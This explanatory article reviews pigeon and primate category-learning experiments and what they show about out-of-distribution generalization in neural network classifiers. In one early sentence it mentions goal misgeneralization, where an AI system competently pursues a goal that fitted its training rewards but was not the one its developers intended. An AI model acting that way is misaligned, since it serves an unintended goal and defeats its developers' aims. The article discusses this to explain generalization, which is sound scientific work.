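# What animal category learning experiments reveal about out-of-distribution concept generalization in AI

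## How can one tell what category a learner has learned?

In category learning, an animal, a person or a machine learns to treat different things as the same. People, for example, call both a kitchen chair and an office chair "chairs" despite their obvious differences (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Animals do something similar without names. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to peck at photographs with people in them and not at others, and that they still did so with photographs they had never seen. Later experimenters taught pigeons to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones and benign breast tissue from malignant. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) collects these two cases and others.

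Engineers also train artificial neural networks to sort pictures, and they need to know what a network will do with cases unlike its training data. This matters more when a learned concept is part of a system's goal, because the system may competently pursue a goal that fitted its training rewards but was not the one its developers intended (goal misgeneralization). Researchers cannot ask a pigeon which concept it has learned, so they have spent some sixty years working out how to tell from animals' behavior alone.

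An animal discriminates when it responds differently to different things, and generalizes when it responds the same way to things it could tell apart. Categorizing requires both. Pusch and colleagues define a category as a set of things that share perceptible features. They reserve "concept" for sets whose members may look different but, for instance, lead to the same outcome or stand in the same relation. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) acknowledge in *Concept Learning in Animals* that the word has no generally accepted definition, and researchers often use it more loosely for whatever the learner acquired that produces its sorting. The loose sense is useful when we don't yet know what the learner acquired.

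### Training and testing

Most experiments use one of two procedures. In a go/no-go task, the animal sees one picture at a time and has one response available. For example, a hungry pigeon sometimes gets grain for pecking at pictures from one group, but gets nothing for pecking at any other picture. *Visual Categorization in Pigeons*, by Huber, describes how Herrnstein and Loveland used this procedure with 40 slides of people and 40 without in each session. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues (1989) used a more controlled version in *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule*. A computer counted pecks during the first ten seconds of each slide, and the bird could earn grain only after that. Their score was P/(P + N), where P is the number of pecks at pictures from the rewarded group and N is the number at the rest. A score of 0.5 means that the bird does not tell the groups apart, and 1.0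 means that it never pecks at a wrong picture.

In a forced-choice task, every picture calls for one of several responses. Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues (1988) put four keys around a screen, one each for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. The pigeon pecked the picture 30 times, then the keys lit up and the bird could choose only one. A bird that guessed would be correct 25% of the time.

Pigeons tend to hold back from pecking at anything unfamiliar, so in a go/no-go task a pigeon may respond "no" to a new picture simply because it is new. A forced-choice task largely removes that problem because the bird has to peck one of the options, but it gives the bird no way to answer "neither".

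With either procedure, the experimenter trains the animal until it reaches a criterion, a chosen level of accuracy. The experimenter then runs a transfer test, which uses items that never appeared in training, to find out what the animal learned. In the four-key experiment, the criterion was 80% correct on 40 slides, ten per category. The birds scored 64% on 40 new slides and 81% on the old ones. They had clearly done more than memorize the 40 old slides, but the 17-point gap suggests that they had memorized some of them, although training did not require it.

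Feedback during a test can spoil the result, because the animal may learn the right answers as it goes. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues guarded against this by giving no grain on some test slides and, on others, counting only the pecks that came before any grain.

### Many rules fit the same examples

A series of examples cannot on its own teach a learner a category, though learning theorists long assumed it could. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) illustrated the assumption with a creature that sees acorns and things that are not acorns, and learns from the series the defining properties of acorns in general.

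Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, shows why with a small example. A learner is rewarded for putting a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The trainer has "bird versus fish" in mind, but "flies versus swims" and "pink versus gray" fit both examples equally well. A learner using "bird versus fish" and one using "flies versus swims" have identical, perfect records until the trainer introduces a penguin. The first then puts the penguin with the flamingo, while the second puts it with the tuna.

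Training on a thousand more flying birds and swimming fish would not help distinguish the two rules, because they agree on every one of those animals. Testing the learner on a penguin reveals little about whether it sorts by color; a gray heron would be a better test of that. In general, n new pictures can be sorted into two groups in 2ⁿ ways (1,024 for ten pictures), and every one of these is logically compatible with a perfect training record.

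The logical point goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which used an invented word, "grue". The University of Notre Dame's *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and no one has. A thousand green emeralds observed so far are therefore also grue, so the same observations fit both the prediction that the next emerald will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. Everyone makes the first prediction, so something besides the evidence must be guiding the choice. In an animal, this includes its senses, its evolved tendencies and its past. In a machine-learning system, researchers call it inductive bias.

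Goodman had already found a similar problem while criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who tried to identify qualities such as colors using only the resemblances between experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives an example with six colored bars. If green appears only on bars that also have black on them, Carnap's method finds black but misses green. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty". A pigeon faces much the same difficulty whenever two features always occur together in its training pictures.

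The intended category is the grouping the trainer has in mind, and a learner generalizes correctly only if its answers match that grouping. A learner that puts the penguin with the tuna has not misread the evidence, and its answer would have been correct if the trainer had meant "flies versus swims". So a failed transfer test does not necessarily mean that the learner failed to learn.

Passing a test can also be misleading. Greene (1983) repeated the experiment with photographs of people and found, according to Huber, that background features also controlled the pigeons' pecking. A bird that relies partly on backgrounds will still do well on new photographs if they have the same sorts of background. Psychologists describe such results in terms of stimulus control, the degree to which a given feature of a display determines the response. The people and the backgrounds can both have some control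 over the birds' responses, so the useful question is how much each had.

Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues included a real counterpart to the penguin in their 1989 experiment. Four pigeons learned to sort drawings of a closed curve and a dot. Two earned grain when the dot lay inside the curve, and two when it lay outside. Every training slide had exactly one dot, so a bird could succeed either by pecking when it saw a dot in the rewarded place or by holding back when it saw one in the other place. Slides with one dot could not show which rule a bird used, but the experimenters also slipped in slides with two dots, one inside and one outside, and slides with none. The birds pecked on 14 of 16 two-dot trials and only 1 of 24 trials with no dot, so a dot in the rewarded place controlled the pecking, and a dot in the other place did not suppress it.

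### Four kinds of transfer test

Transfer tests differ in how the new items depart from the old ones. Four kinds recur in work on animals and on machines.

| Test | What is new | Example from picture sorting | Out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-example test | Fresh items of the same kinds as in training | Training on photographs of cats and cars, then other photographs of cats and cars | No |
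| New-kind test | Kinds of thing absent from training | Training on mammals and birds as "animate", then a spider | Yes |
| New-range test | Feature values outside those in training | Training on small pictures of chairs, then chairs at three times the size | Yes |
| Cue-conflict test | Features that always went together now come apart | Training on ordinary cats and elephants, then a cat with an elephant's skin | Yes |

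Machine-learning researchers call an item out-of-distribution when its source differs systematically from that of the training items. The new-example test draws its items from the same source as the training items, so they are not out-of-distribution. Engineers routinely run the same kind of test when they set aside part of their data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. The four-key pigeon experiment was also a test of this kind, so the birds' 64% score is weak evidence of how they would have handled, say, a cartoon of a cat.

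Researchers have long used new-range tests in animal learning because the results form a curve. This curve, called a generalization gradient, shows how strongly an animal responds as one feature, such as the wavelength of a light, moves away from its training value. A steep gradient means that the feature strongly controls the response, and a flat one means that the animal pays it little attention. Size is a reasonable feature to test in pigeons because, as Pusch and colleagues note, they cope much less well than people with changes in an object's size, viewpoint or location.

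The cat with an elephant's skin comes from work on neural networks by Geirhos and colleagues (2018), which Wang cites. A network may label the picture "elephant" because it sorts by texture, while a person, who sorts by shape, still sees a cat. This can happen even though the network and the person perform similarly on standard tests. Ordinary photographs rarely separate shape from texture, since elephant-shaped things nearly always have elephant skin.

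One item can belong to more than one kind of test. For a learner that has seen only flying birds and swimming fish, a penguin is a new kind of animal and also has two cues that conflict. New-kind tests are harder to interpret on their own, because a new kind may happen to share a surface feature with the old ones. Zhang and colleagues, who gave three monkeys many sorting tasks in 2026, therefore added controls for cues such as color and fur texture.

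### How a neural network classifier learns

A neural network image classifier is a program that takes in an image as a list of numbers, typically three for each pixel, and outputs a score for each category. It computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. A new network's weights are random, so its first answers are no better than guesses.

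Training repeats one cycle many times. The program feeds the network a labeled image, turns the network's scores into probabilities, and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the answer was. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a transfer test, engineers freeze the weights and feed in new images. Freezing the weights prevents the network from learning during the test, just as withholding grain does for a pigeon.

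The intended category appears nowhere in this cycle. To the program, "bird" is only the name of an output slot. For n training images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the loss of a network f is

L(f) = −(1/n) Σ log p_f(yᵢ | xᵢ).

If two networks f and g assign the same probabilities to every training image, then L(f) = L(g), however much they differ on penguins. Which one training produces therefore depends on other things, including the network's design, its starting weights and which features it can learn most easily. Like a pigeon in a forced-choice task, a standard classifier of this kind has no "neither" option, so it has to divide its probabilities among the available categories even when a picture belongs to none of them.

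### Herrnstein's five levels

A transfer test can also indicate how abstract the learned category is. In 1990 Herrnstein proposed five ordered levels for classifying what animals do.

1. **Discrimination.** The animal tells one thing from another.
2. **Categorization by rote.** It learns which response goes with each item on a list. Pigeons are good at this: Herrnstein and de Villiers (1980) found that they could learn even an arbitrary division of 80 slides within a dozen or so sessions.
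3. **Open-ended categories.** The animal extends its response to new items that resemble the old ones.
4. **Concepts.** The members belong together by more than resemblance, so that when the outcome attached to some of them changes, the animal changes its response to the others as well.
5. **Abstract relations.** The animal responds to how things stand to one another, as with "same" or "inside", whatever the things look like.

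Huber matches the three middle levels with three rival theories of how a learner stores a category, and acknowledges that the match is imperfect. An animal that passes a test with new examples is above the second level, but the test alone can't show that it is above the third. Even an animal at a high level may have learned a different category from the intended one, because "flies versus swims" is just as open-ended as "bird versus fish".

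The curve-and-dot task was meant to get pigeons to the top level. After 49 sessions with the plain drawings, none of the four birds showed appreciable discrimination. The experimenters then colored the inside of each curve bright red, and the birds soon learned. They next used a darker red, and finally the same black as the background. The birds then scored between 0.68 and 0.80 on new curves, compared with more than 0.9 on familiar ones. Herrnstein and colleagues took this as a limited grasp of "inside". They also warned that earlier work had often found a pigeon's general concept to be "contaminated by specific features of stimuli used in training".

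## Do animals apply a trained category to pictures they have never seen?

Pigeons usually do, though they score somewhat lower on new pictures than on familiar ones. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, describe this as the typical result of fifty years of experiments, with categories including cars, cartoons and human facial expressions. Dogs, bears and primates have passed similar tests, according to Wasserman (2016), in *Conceptualization in pigeons*. In the clearest exception, pigeons learned their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones.

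### People, trees, water and one woman

Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons had sorted new photographs by whether they showed people. *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) extended the work to three more categories. Four pigeons learned to peck at pictures with trees, three at pictures with water, and four at pictures of a particular woman, whom a photographer had followed on and off for about a year.

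Each category had between 1,600 and 1,840 pictures, half with the target and half without, and they were not easy to classify. The water pictures ranged from aerial views of the Atlantic to small, obscure puddles, while snow and ice counted as "no water". The trees were photographed in all four New England seasons and were often far away or partly hidden.

In each session, the birds saw 80 slides for about half a minute each. They sometimes got grain for pecking at a target slide, but never for pecking at any other slide. Pecking at a non-target slide could also keep it on the screen longer. After about 75 sessions with a pool of 500 to 700 pictures, the birds had ten sessions with only new pictures.

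The experimenters ranked the slides in these sessions by how fast the bird pecked at each. The score, p, is the share of all possible pairs of one target slide and one non-target slide in which the bird pecked faster at the target, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1.0 means perfect discrimination. On new pictures the birds averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, about the same as in ordinary training sessions.

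Most of the birds correctly rejected a picture of celery, although it is green and leafy. Most also rejected a picture of the woman's husband wearing her scarf and one of a different woman in her apartment. The experimenters chose these examples afterwards to illustrate the range of pictures, so they are suggestive at most.

As a better check on whether a flicker of light or a click from the equipment was giving the answers away, Herrnstein and colleagues tested the birds on two sets of new pictures, one they judged easy and one they judged hard. On the hard set, nine of the 11 birds fell to roughly chance, which a stray click could not explain. On the easy set, four birds did better than usual, five did about as well as usual, and two that had seen the hard set the day before failed. The researchers concluded that the birds' categories were "at least correlated with what we ourselves are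 looking at".

Pigeons are very unlikely to be born with a category for one particular woman, even if they might conceivably be born with one for trees. Herrnstein and colleagues therefore argued that whatever is innate must be more general. It would act as what machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias, narrowing down the many categories that fit the same training pictures.

### Four categories, then sixteen

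Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues at the University of Iowa reported the four-key experiment with cats, flowers, cars and chairs in *Conceptual Behavior in Pigeons* (1988). Their pigeons learned the man-made categories as quickly as the natural ones.

Those birds had apparently memorized some of their training slides. To prevent this, the Iowa group showed pigeons 2,000 slides of people, flowers, cars and chairs, 40 a day for 50 days, without repeating any. Every trial therefore tested transfer as well as training the birds. Wasserman reports that four birds rose from chance (25%) to 70% over the last ten days. Four others alternated between days with the same 40 slides and days with slides they would see only once. They ended at 85% on the repeated slides and 66% on the others. So pigeons can learn a category without seeing any picture twice, but they do considerably better on pictures they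 have seen repeatedly.

The Iowa group tested whether pigeons transferred categories to new slides only because they couldn't tell them from the old ones. They trained pigeons to peck one key for half of the cat slides and a second key for the other half, with two more keys for two sets of another kind of object, such as flowers. The birds reached 72% correct, so they could tell the two sets of cats apart. When they made a mistake, they chose the other key for the same kind of object 56% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random errors.

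Soto and Wasserman add that the birds in this task first learned which pair of keys went with which kind of object, and only later which key went with which slide. The first strategy earns food on only half the trials, so the birds grouped the pictures by kind even when they lost food by doing so.

Wasserman's group later raised the number of categories to sixteen, including babies, bottles, shoes and trees. They used eight black-and-white photographs per category and gave each category its own symbol for the bird to peck. In a 2007 version, three birds trained on the categories one after another, and two completed all sixteen. After the fifteenth category, those two scored 76% on training photographs and 38% on new ones, compared with 7% expected by chance.

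Finding the right symbol among so many was itself hard for the birds. In a 2015 version of the experiment, three birds trained on all sixteen categories from the start but chose between only two symbols on each trial, one right and one wrong. They scored 73% on training photographs and 69% on new ones, with chance at 50%.

### Slower learning of pseudocategories

A pseudocategory is a set of unrelated items that the experimenter gives the same label. In one Iowa experiment, some pigeons sorted slides of cats, flowers, cars and chairs using one key for each kind. Others sorted the same slides into four pseudocategories, each an equal mixture of all four kinds. After about 40 days, the first group was 79% correct and the second was 44% correct.

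Since chance was 25%, the second group had evidently memorized some of the slides. Nothing else could have told them which key was right.

The 35-point difference means that pigeons see the members of a human category as more like one another than like the rest. If every slide looked equally different from every other, shuffling the labels would not have slowed learning. But suppose that a pigeon learns to peck the top-left key for one cat, and that other cats look similar to it. The pigeon will then tend to peck the same key for them too. This is correct for every cat when the categories are true ones, but with pseudocategories most of the other cats belong to different keys, so the bird makes errors that it must unlearn one slide at a time.

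This does not show that the birds have the intended category. Cats could look alike to a pigeon because of their fur, their outline or the furniture they sit on, and any of these similarities would speed up learning.

*Stepwise Conceptualization in Pigeons* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2016) reports a related control. Eight pigeons saw two pictures of breast tissue side by side, one benign and one malignant, and had to learn which one earned food. After learning one pair, they moved on to a new one. For some birds the same kind of tissue was always correct, while for the rest the correct kind changed unpredictably from pair to pair.

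By the tenth to twelfth pairs, the consistent group exceeded 90% correct within the first few trials of each new pair. The inconsistent group also improved, but only to just above 70%. So some of the consistent group's improvement came from practice at learning new pairs, and the rest came from the category.

### More training pictures, better transfer

The number of different training pictures has a large effect on transfer. In another Iowa experiment with pictures of cats, flowers, cars and chairs, three groups of four pigeons had 48 training trials a day. One group saw one picture per category 12 times a day, another saw four pictures per category three times each, and the third saw 12 pictures per category once each.

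| Training pictures per category | Days to reach 70% correct | Correct on new pictures (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 27% |
| 4 | 11 | 45% |
| 12 | 22 | 62% |

Birds trained on more pictures per category learned more slowly but did better on new pictures. All three groups met the same criterion in training, yet the birds trained on one picture per category performed close to chance on new ones. Wasserman suggests that the more pictures a bird remembers, the more likely it is that one of them resembles the new picture.

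The number of examples a learner needs probably depends on how varied the category is. Herrnstein and colleagues cite an unpublished study by John Cerella in which pigeons may have generalized to other oak-leaf silhouettes after training with one oak leaf and 40 other shapes. Oak-leaf silhouettes presumably vary much less than photographs of cats do.

### Tissue slides and mammograms

*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) provides the clearest contrast between transfer and memorization. The researchers trained pigeons on three tasks from breast cancer diagnosis. In each task, the bird pecked at a medical image and then chose a blue or yellow button. During transfer tests, either button brought food so that the reward gave no feedback on the bird's choice.

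The easiest task was to tell benign from malignant tissue on stained microscope slides. Four birds started with 24 images at low magnification, half benign, and went from 50% to 85% correct in 15 days. They then scored 87% on familiar images and 85% on new ones. The experimenters trained half the birds on one set of 24 images and tested them on another, and did the reverse for the other half, to check that the result wasn't due to a lucky choice of images.

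Four other birds were about as quick to learn to spot tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer, on pieces of mammograms (breast X-rays). On the first day of testing, they scored 83% on familiar images and 69% on new ones.

The hardest task was to judge whether a mass on a mammogram was benign or malignant. Four birds trained for 80 days on 20 images, which the experimenters rotated and flipped to discourage memorization. Two birds reached about 80% correct and the other two about 60%. On the first day of testing, the four birds averaged 71% on familiar images and 50% on new ones, which is chance. Over the next four days they averaged 74% and 44%. Even the two best birds showed no reliable transfer to new images, and Levenson and colleagues concluded that the birds had memorized the training images.

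Accuracies from tasks with different chance levels are hard to compare directly. One rough measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that carries over to new pictures, or (new − chance) / (familiar − chance). It is 100% if a bird does equally well on new and familiar pictures and 0% if it guesses on the new ones.

| Task | Chance | Familiar pictures | New pictures | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
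| Cats, flowers, cars and chairs | 25% | 81% | 64% | 70% |
| Categories added one by one, after 15 | 7% | 76% | 38% | 45% |
| Sixteen categories at once | 50% | 73% | 69% | 83% |
| Breast tissue, full color | 50% | 87% | 85% | 95% |
| Calcium deposits | 50% | 83% | 69% | 58% |
| Breast masses | 50% | 71% | 50% | 0% |

The percentages in the last column are imprecise because each comes from only a handful of birds. Still, the birds that learned sixteen categories at once and the birds that learned breast masses did almost equally well on familiar pictures, at 73% and 71%. The sixteen-category birds carried over most of what they had learned to new pictures, while the breast-mass birds carried over nothing. An observer could not have told from training accuracy alone which birds had learned something general. The same is true of a neural network, whose training loss can fall because it has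 learned a feature that members of the category share or because it has fitted the images one by one.

Levenson and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task to explain the pigeons' poor results on masses. The signs of malignancy in a mass, such as a star-shaped edge, are very subtle, and a panel of radiologists scored only about 80% on these masses. The number of training images is an unlikely explanation, since the birds had 20 images of masses and 24 of tissue. The tissue slides were fairly straightforward cases and may have differed in overall texture, which pigeons are good at using. Levenson and colleagues also suggest that looking for calcium deposits resembles looking for seeds on cluttered ground.

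The birds may then have memorized the pictures because they found no feature that reliably separated the two groups, and 80 days of practice gave them plenty of time to do so. Given the experiment with one, four and 12 pictures, a larger and more varied set of masses might have helped, but Levenson and colleagues did not try one.

Color and brightness evidently helped the pigeons more with new images than in training, though the birds could manage without them. Four other pigeons learned from tissue images that the experimenters had converted to a single purplish hue and adjusted to similar brightness. These birds also reached 85% in training, but scored only about 70% on new images of the same sort.

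The same four birds later saw compressed versions of the single-hue images, which had lost some detail. Without feedback, they scored 94% on the uncompressed images, 79% on images compressed to a fifteenth of their original file size, and 73% on images compressed to a twenty-seventh. After 15 days of training with feedback, the scores rose to 95%, 92% and 90%.

Levenson and colleagues also pooled the four birds' votes on the single-hue images, and the pooled score separated benign from malignant tissue almost perfectly (0.99 on the same scale as Herrnstein's p). By then the birds had trained on all of these images, so the score is not evidence of transfer.

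### How new were the new pictures?

Nearly all of these successes were on new-example tests. The new trees came from the same photographer as the old ones, the new cars and chairs from the same slide library, and the new tissue images from the same hospital's routine cases, prepared with the same stain. Pseudocategory experiments compare speeds of learning, so they don't test transfer.

A few tests used pictures that differed systematically from the training pictures. Most birds failed on the hard pictures of trees, water and the woman, although people also find many of these difficult. Compressed images, a change of format, lowered the birds' scores by 15 to 21 points until they had feedback. Levenson and colleagues also tested birds at a higher magnification than in training, a mild test of generalization to a new range. The birds did better than chance, but worse than at the magnification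 they knew.

In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained four pigeons to sort ultrasound videos of normal and abnormal hearts. A neural network had marked the heart's main pumping chamber in each video with a red overlay, which made the chamber's movement easier to see. The birds took 42 to 90 daily sessions to learn the task. They then sorted new videos that also had the overlay with accuracy well above chance.

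Orr and colleagues then showed the birds their training videos without the overlay. This was a cue-conflict test, because the overlay and the beating heart had always appeared together. The pigeons tended to choose "normal" whatever the video showed, and did worse than chance on the abnormal hearts. The experimenters then tried fading the overlay in steps of 10%, still rewarding correct answers with food, but no bird learned to do without it. People coped better without the overlay. Of 62 students who trained with it, 28 learned the task. The experimenters tested 12 of those 28 without the overlay, and they still scored above chance on both familiar and new videos.

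## Why does one feature and not another control the choice?

Features that predict the same outcome compete for control of an animal's choices. According to the most influential account, an animal learns only while the outcome differs from what it expects. If one feature is easy to notice, or the animal learned about it first, the animal can come to expect the outcome from that feature alone. Other features then gain little control, even if they are just as reliable. The feature that gains control may not be the one the trainer had in mind, but the animal may still sort new pictures well.

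### Passing a transfer test with an unintended feature

D'Amato and van Sant (1988), in *The person concept in monkeys*, trained capuchin monkeys to tell slides with people from slides without. The monkeys did well on new slides, but they tended to respond "person" to slides that had a patch of red and no people, such as one of a slice of watermelon. Skin and clothing presumably made red patches common in the slides of people, so looking for red would have helped on new slides too.

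Captivity may encourage this sort of solution. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, a 2015 comparison of people and macaques, points out that monkeys raised in captivity have rarely seen objects in their usual surroundings. These monkeys may therefore have to treat a photograph as a collection of physical features.

Macaques can use the curvature of contours to tell animate from inanimate things. In *Curvilinear features are important for animate/inanimate categorization in macaques* (Yetter and colleagues, 2021), monkeys sorted 1,000 new images with high accuracy after a little training. The experimenters then used an algorithm to distort each object's overall shape while keeping its smaller-scale features. The monkeys still did better than chance, and the amount of curved contour in an image predicted how well they did. Curvature is a useful cue because animals,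 unlike man-made objects, have few straight edges, though some man-made objects, such as teapots, are also curved.

Researchers have analyzed "person" more thoroughly than any other category in pigeons. Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber scrambled photographs, turned them upside down, removed their color and deleted parts of the body. According to Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013), in *Categorization of birds, mammals, and chimeras by pigeons*, color and the local details of the people mattered a great deal, heads and hands mattered more than other parts of the body, and the arrangement of the parts also had some effect. Aust and Huber also showed their pigeons dolls, other primates, other mammals and birds. According to Soto and Wasserman, the more features each of these shared with people, the more the pigeons responded to it.

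Cook and his co-workers then did a similar analysis. Five pigeons earned grain for pecking at line drawings of birds, but not for pecking at drawings of mammals. The drawings came from 19th-century journals and magazines and had no color, which pigeons otherwise tend to rely on. The experimenters altered the drawings in several ways.

| Change to the drawing | Effect on the pigeons' sorting |
|---|---|
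| Background removed | Little or none |
| Animal removed, background left | Mostly lost |
| Bird's head on a mammal's body, or the reverse | Followed the body |
| Mammals with two legs, birds with four | Little or none |
| Head, trunk and rear in the wrong order but close together | Little or none |
| Inside of the animal filled with one shade | Lost in three birds, weaker in two |
| Body rotated | Mostly lost |

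Cook and colleagues concluded that the pigeons relied mainly on the axis of the body, which in the training drawings averaged 44° from the horizontal for birds and 17° for mammals. Swapping the heads and legs doesn't change this axis, which explains why those features hardly mattered.

But the pigeons can't have relied on the axis alone. A pigeon that used nothing else should have pecked at mammals tilted to a bird's usual angle and ignored birds laid flat, but most of the pigeons stopped telling the two groups apart. They also did badly with plain outlines, which show the axis clearly. The texture inside the body evidently influenced their choices too.

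Individual birds can pass the same test by using different features. In *Digital embryos*, Pusch, Packheiser and colleagues (2022) trained eight pigeons to sort two families of lumpy computer-generated objects. The researchers "evolved" both families from a single ancestor shape, so members of a family resembled one another without being identical. The birds trained on 20 objects from each family and were then tested on ten new ones from each. They averaged 92% correct on the familiar objects and 91% on the new ones.

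A touch screen recorded where on each object the birds pecked, which gives a rough idea of where they were attending. A simple program then guessed an object's family from the location of a single peck, by taking the most common family among the 15 nearest pecks in a set of 250. For seven of the birds, the program was right between 64% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The places pecked most overlapped little from bird to bird. The eighth bird pecked on the left side of every object, regardless of family, and still sorted them very accurately, so peck location is an imperfect guide to what a bird has noticed.

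Researchers can also find out what controls a choice by comparing how fast a learner picks up two groupings. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* (2024) used short animations of moving shapes, in some of which one shape appears to knock another into motion. Some learners had to separate causal events from non-causal ones. Others had to separate two groups that differed just as much in timing and position but not in causality. People learned the causal grouping faster. Baboons learned both equally well and sorted new events correctly. They had apparently used timing and position alone, although a simple transfer test would have suggested that they understood the events as people do.

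### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their rule for how much an animal learns on each trial in 1972. Every cue i has an associative strength Vᵢ, which measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome when it sees that cue. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV).

Here αᵢ is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the strength that the outcome can support, usually 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so λ − ΣV is the gap between what happened and what the animal expected, and this error drives learning. The sum matters because it makes each cue's change in strength depend on what the other cues already predict.

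Suppose a monkey gets food for responding to pictures that always contain a red patch, with a salience of 0.3, and a person's outline, with a salience of 0.1. Let β be 0.5 and λ be 1, and let both strengths start at zero. On the first trial the gap is 1, so red gains 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 and the outline gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. These gains reduce the gap to 0.8, so both features gain less on the second trial.

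| After trial | Red patch | Outline | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Red gains three times as much strength as the outline on every trial, so it ends up three times as strong. The two strengths must add up to 1, because learning stops only when the gap is zero, so red ends at 0.75 and the outline at 0.25. If the monkey responds only when the total strength is above 0.5, it will respond to a slice of watermelon but not to a person without any red.

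Psychologists call this effect overshadowing. The outline is a perfectly reliable cue, and if the monkey had trained with it alone, its strength would have climbed to 1, but slowly. Each trial would have closed 5% of the remaining gap to 1, compared with 20% when the two cues are trained together. More training with both cues adds almost nothing to the outline's strength, because their combined strength is already close to 1.

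Blocking happens when the animal learns about one cue first. Suppose the monkey trains with the red patch alone until its strength is 1, and the experimenter then adds the outline to every picture. The gap is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the outline gains no strength. If the first stage had ended with red at 0.9, the two cues would have shared the remaining 0.1 in the ratio 3:1, and the outline would have ended at 0.025, a tenth of what it gets when both cues are there from the start.

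Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking in the late 1960s. He taught rats that a noise signaled a shock, then added a light to the noise, and the rats learned almost nothing about the light. The effect is less dependable than textbooks suggest. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes et al., 2016) reports 15 experiments with rodents that failed to find it.

### Features of the category and features of the picture

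A photograph of a cat shares some features with many other cat photographs and has others of its own, such as a stain on the carpet. Soto and Wasserman built their common-elements model on this distinction. It represents each picture as a set of elements, which are category-specific if many members of a category activate them and stimulus-specific if few do. On each trial, the model chooses the response with the highest predicted reward, then adjusts the connections of the active elements according to the prediction error.

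In a simplified version, a category has n training pictures, each with one feature that all the pictures share and one unique feature, and all the features are equally salient. Whenever a picture appears, its two features gain the same amount of strength, so the strength of the shared feature equals the sum of the strengths of all the unique features. At the end of training, the strengths of each picture's two features must add up to 1, so the shared feature has a strength of n/(n + 1) and each unique feature has a strength of 1/(n + 1).

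Of the features learned in training, a new picture contains only the shared one. The shared feature's strength is 0.50 after training with one picture, 0.80 with four and 0.92 with 12. These strengths are not percentages correct, but they rise in the same order as the scores of the Iowa pigeons that trained on one, four and 12 pictures per category. The full model also reproduces the slower learning with larger sets, because each picture's own feature gets fewer trials.

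The same reasoning explains why pigeons grouped cats together even when half of the cats were assigned to a different key. Shared features appear on far more trials than individual ones, so the birds learn about them sooner.

Soto and Wasserman tested the model with a blocking experiment. Pigeons first learned pseudocategories, in which pictures of the same kind of object went with different keys. The shared features are useless in that task, so the birds must rely on features of the individual pictures. The experimenters then removed half of the pictures so that the rest formed true categories. For example, if half of the cars had gone with the left key and half with the right, only the left-key cars might remain. The birds already knew the correct key for every remaining picture, so they made few errors, and the model therefore predicts that they would learn little about what the cars had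 in common. They transferred less well to new objects than pigeons that had trained only on the true categories. People showed the same effect.

Both groups of birds trained on the same true categories, yet the group with extra practice generalized worse. The feature that would have supported transfer was present on every trial, but the birds were no longer making errors that could teach them about it.

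In an overshadowing experiment, pigeons saw two objects on each display. For some pigeons, both objects predicted the correct response. For example, airplanes and chairs might appear together and always go with the same key. For other pigeons, only one of the objects was informative. When the experimenters tested new objects, the birds did worse with a category if it had shared the display with another informative category.

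Pigeons normally get better at recognizing new views of an object after training with several views of it. Soto and colleagues trained one group with elongated objects, in views where the direction of the long axis predicted which object it was. Another group saw the same views of stubbier objects, which had no such axis. The group trained on stubbier objects sorted new views better than chance, but the group trained on elongated objects did worse than chance, so those birds must have been using something that indicated the wrong object in the new views. Training with several views did not help them, because a feature specific to those views was enough to identify the objects.

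The model also explains an asymmetry in how pigeons learn about people. Edwards and Honig found that pigeons quickly learned to peck at scenes with people and not at the same scenes without them. When the empty scenes earned food instead, the birds learned much more slowly, about as slowly as with pseudocategories. Under error-driven learning, the shared features of people start gaining strength as soon as pictures with people earn food. But a feature can come to suppress a response only after the animal has begun to expect food and doesn't get it, so when empty scenes earn food, the bird has to learn about many different backgrounds first.

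This difference also appeared in a cue-conflict test by Aust and Huber, who showed pigeons pictures of people on backgrounds that had been paired with the opposite outcome in training. Pigeons that had earned food for pecking at people kept responding to the people, including new ones, while pigeons that had earned food for pecking at scenes without people showed no clear preference. Both groups had learned to separate the same two categories, but the presence of a person strongly controlled choices only in the group rewarded for pecking at people.

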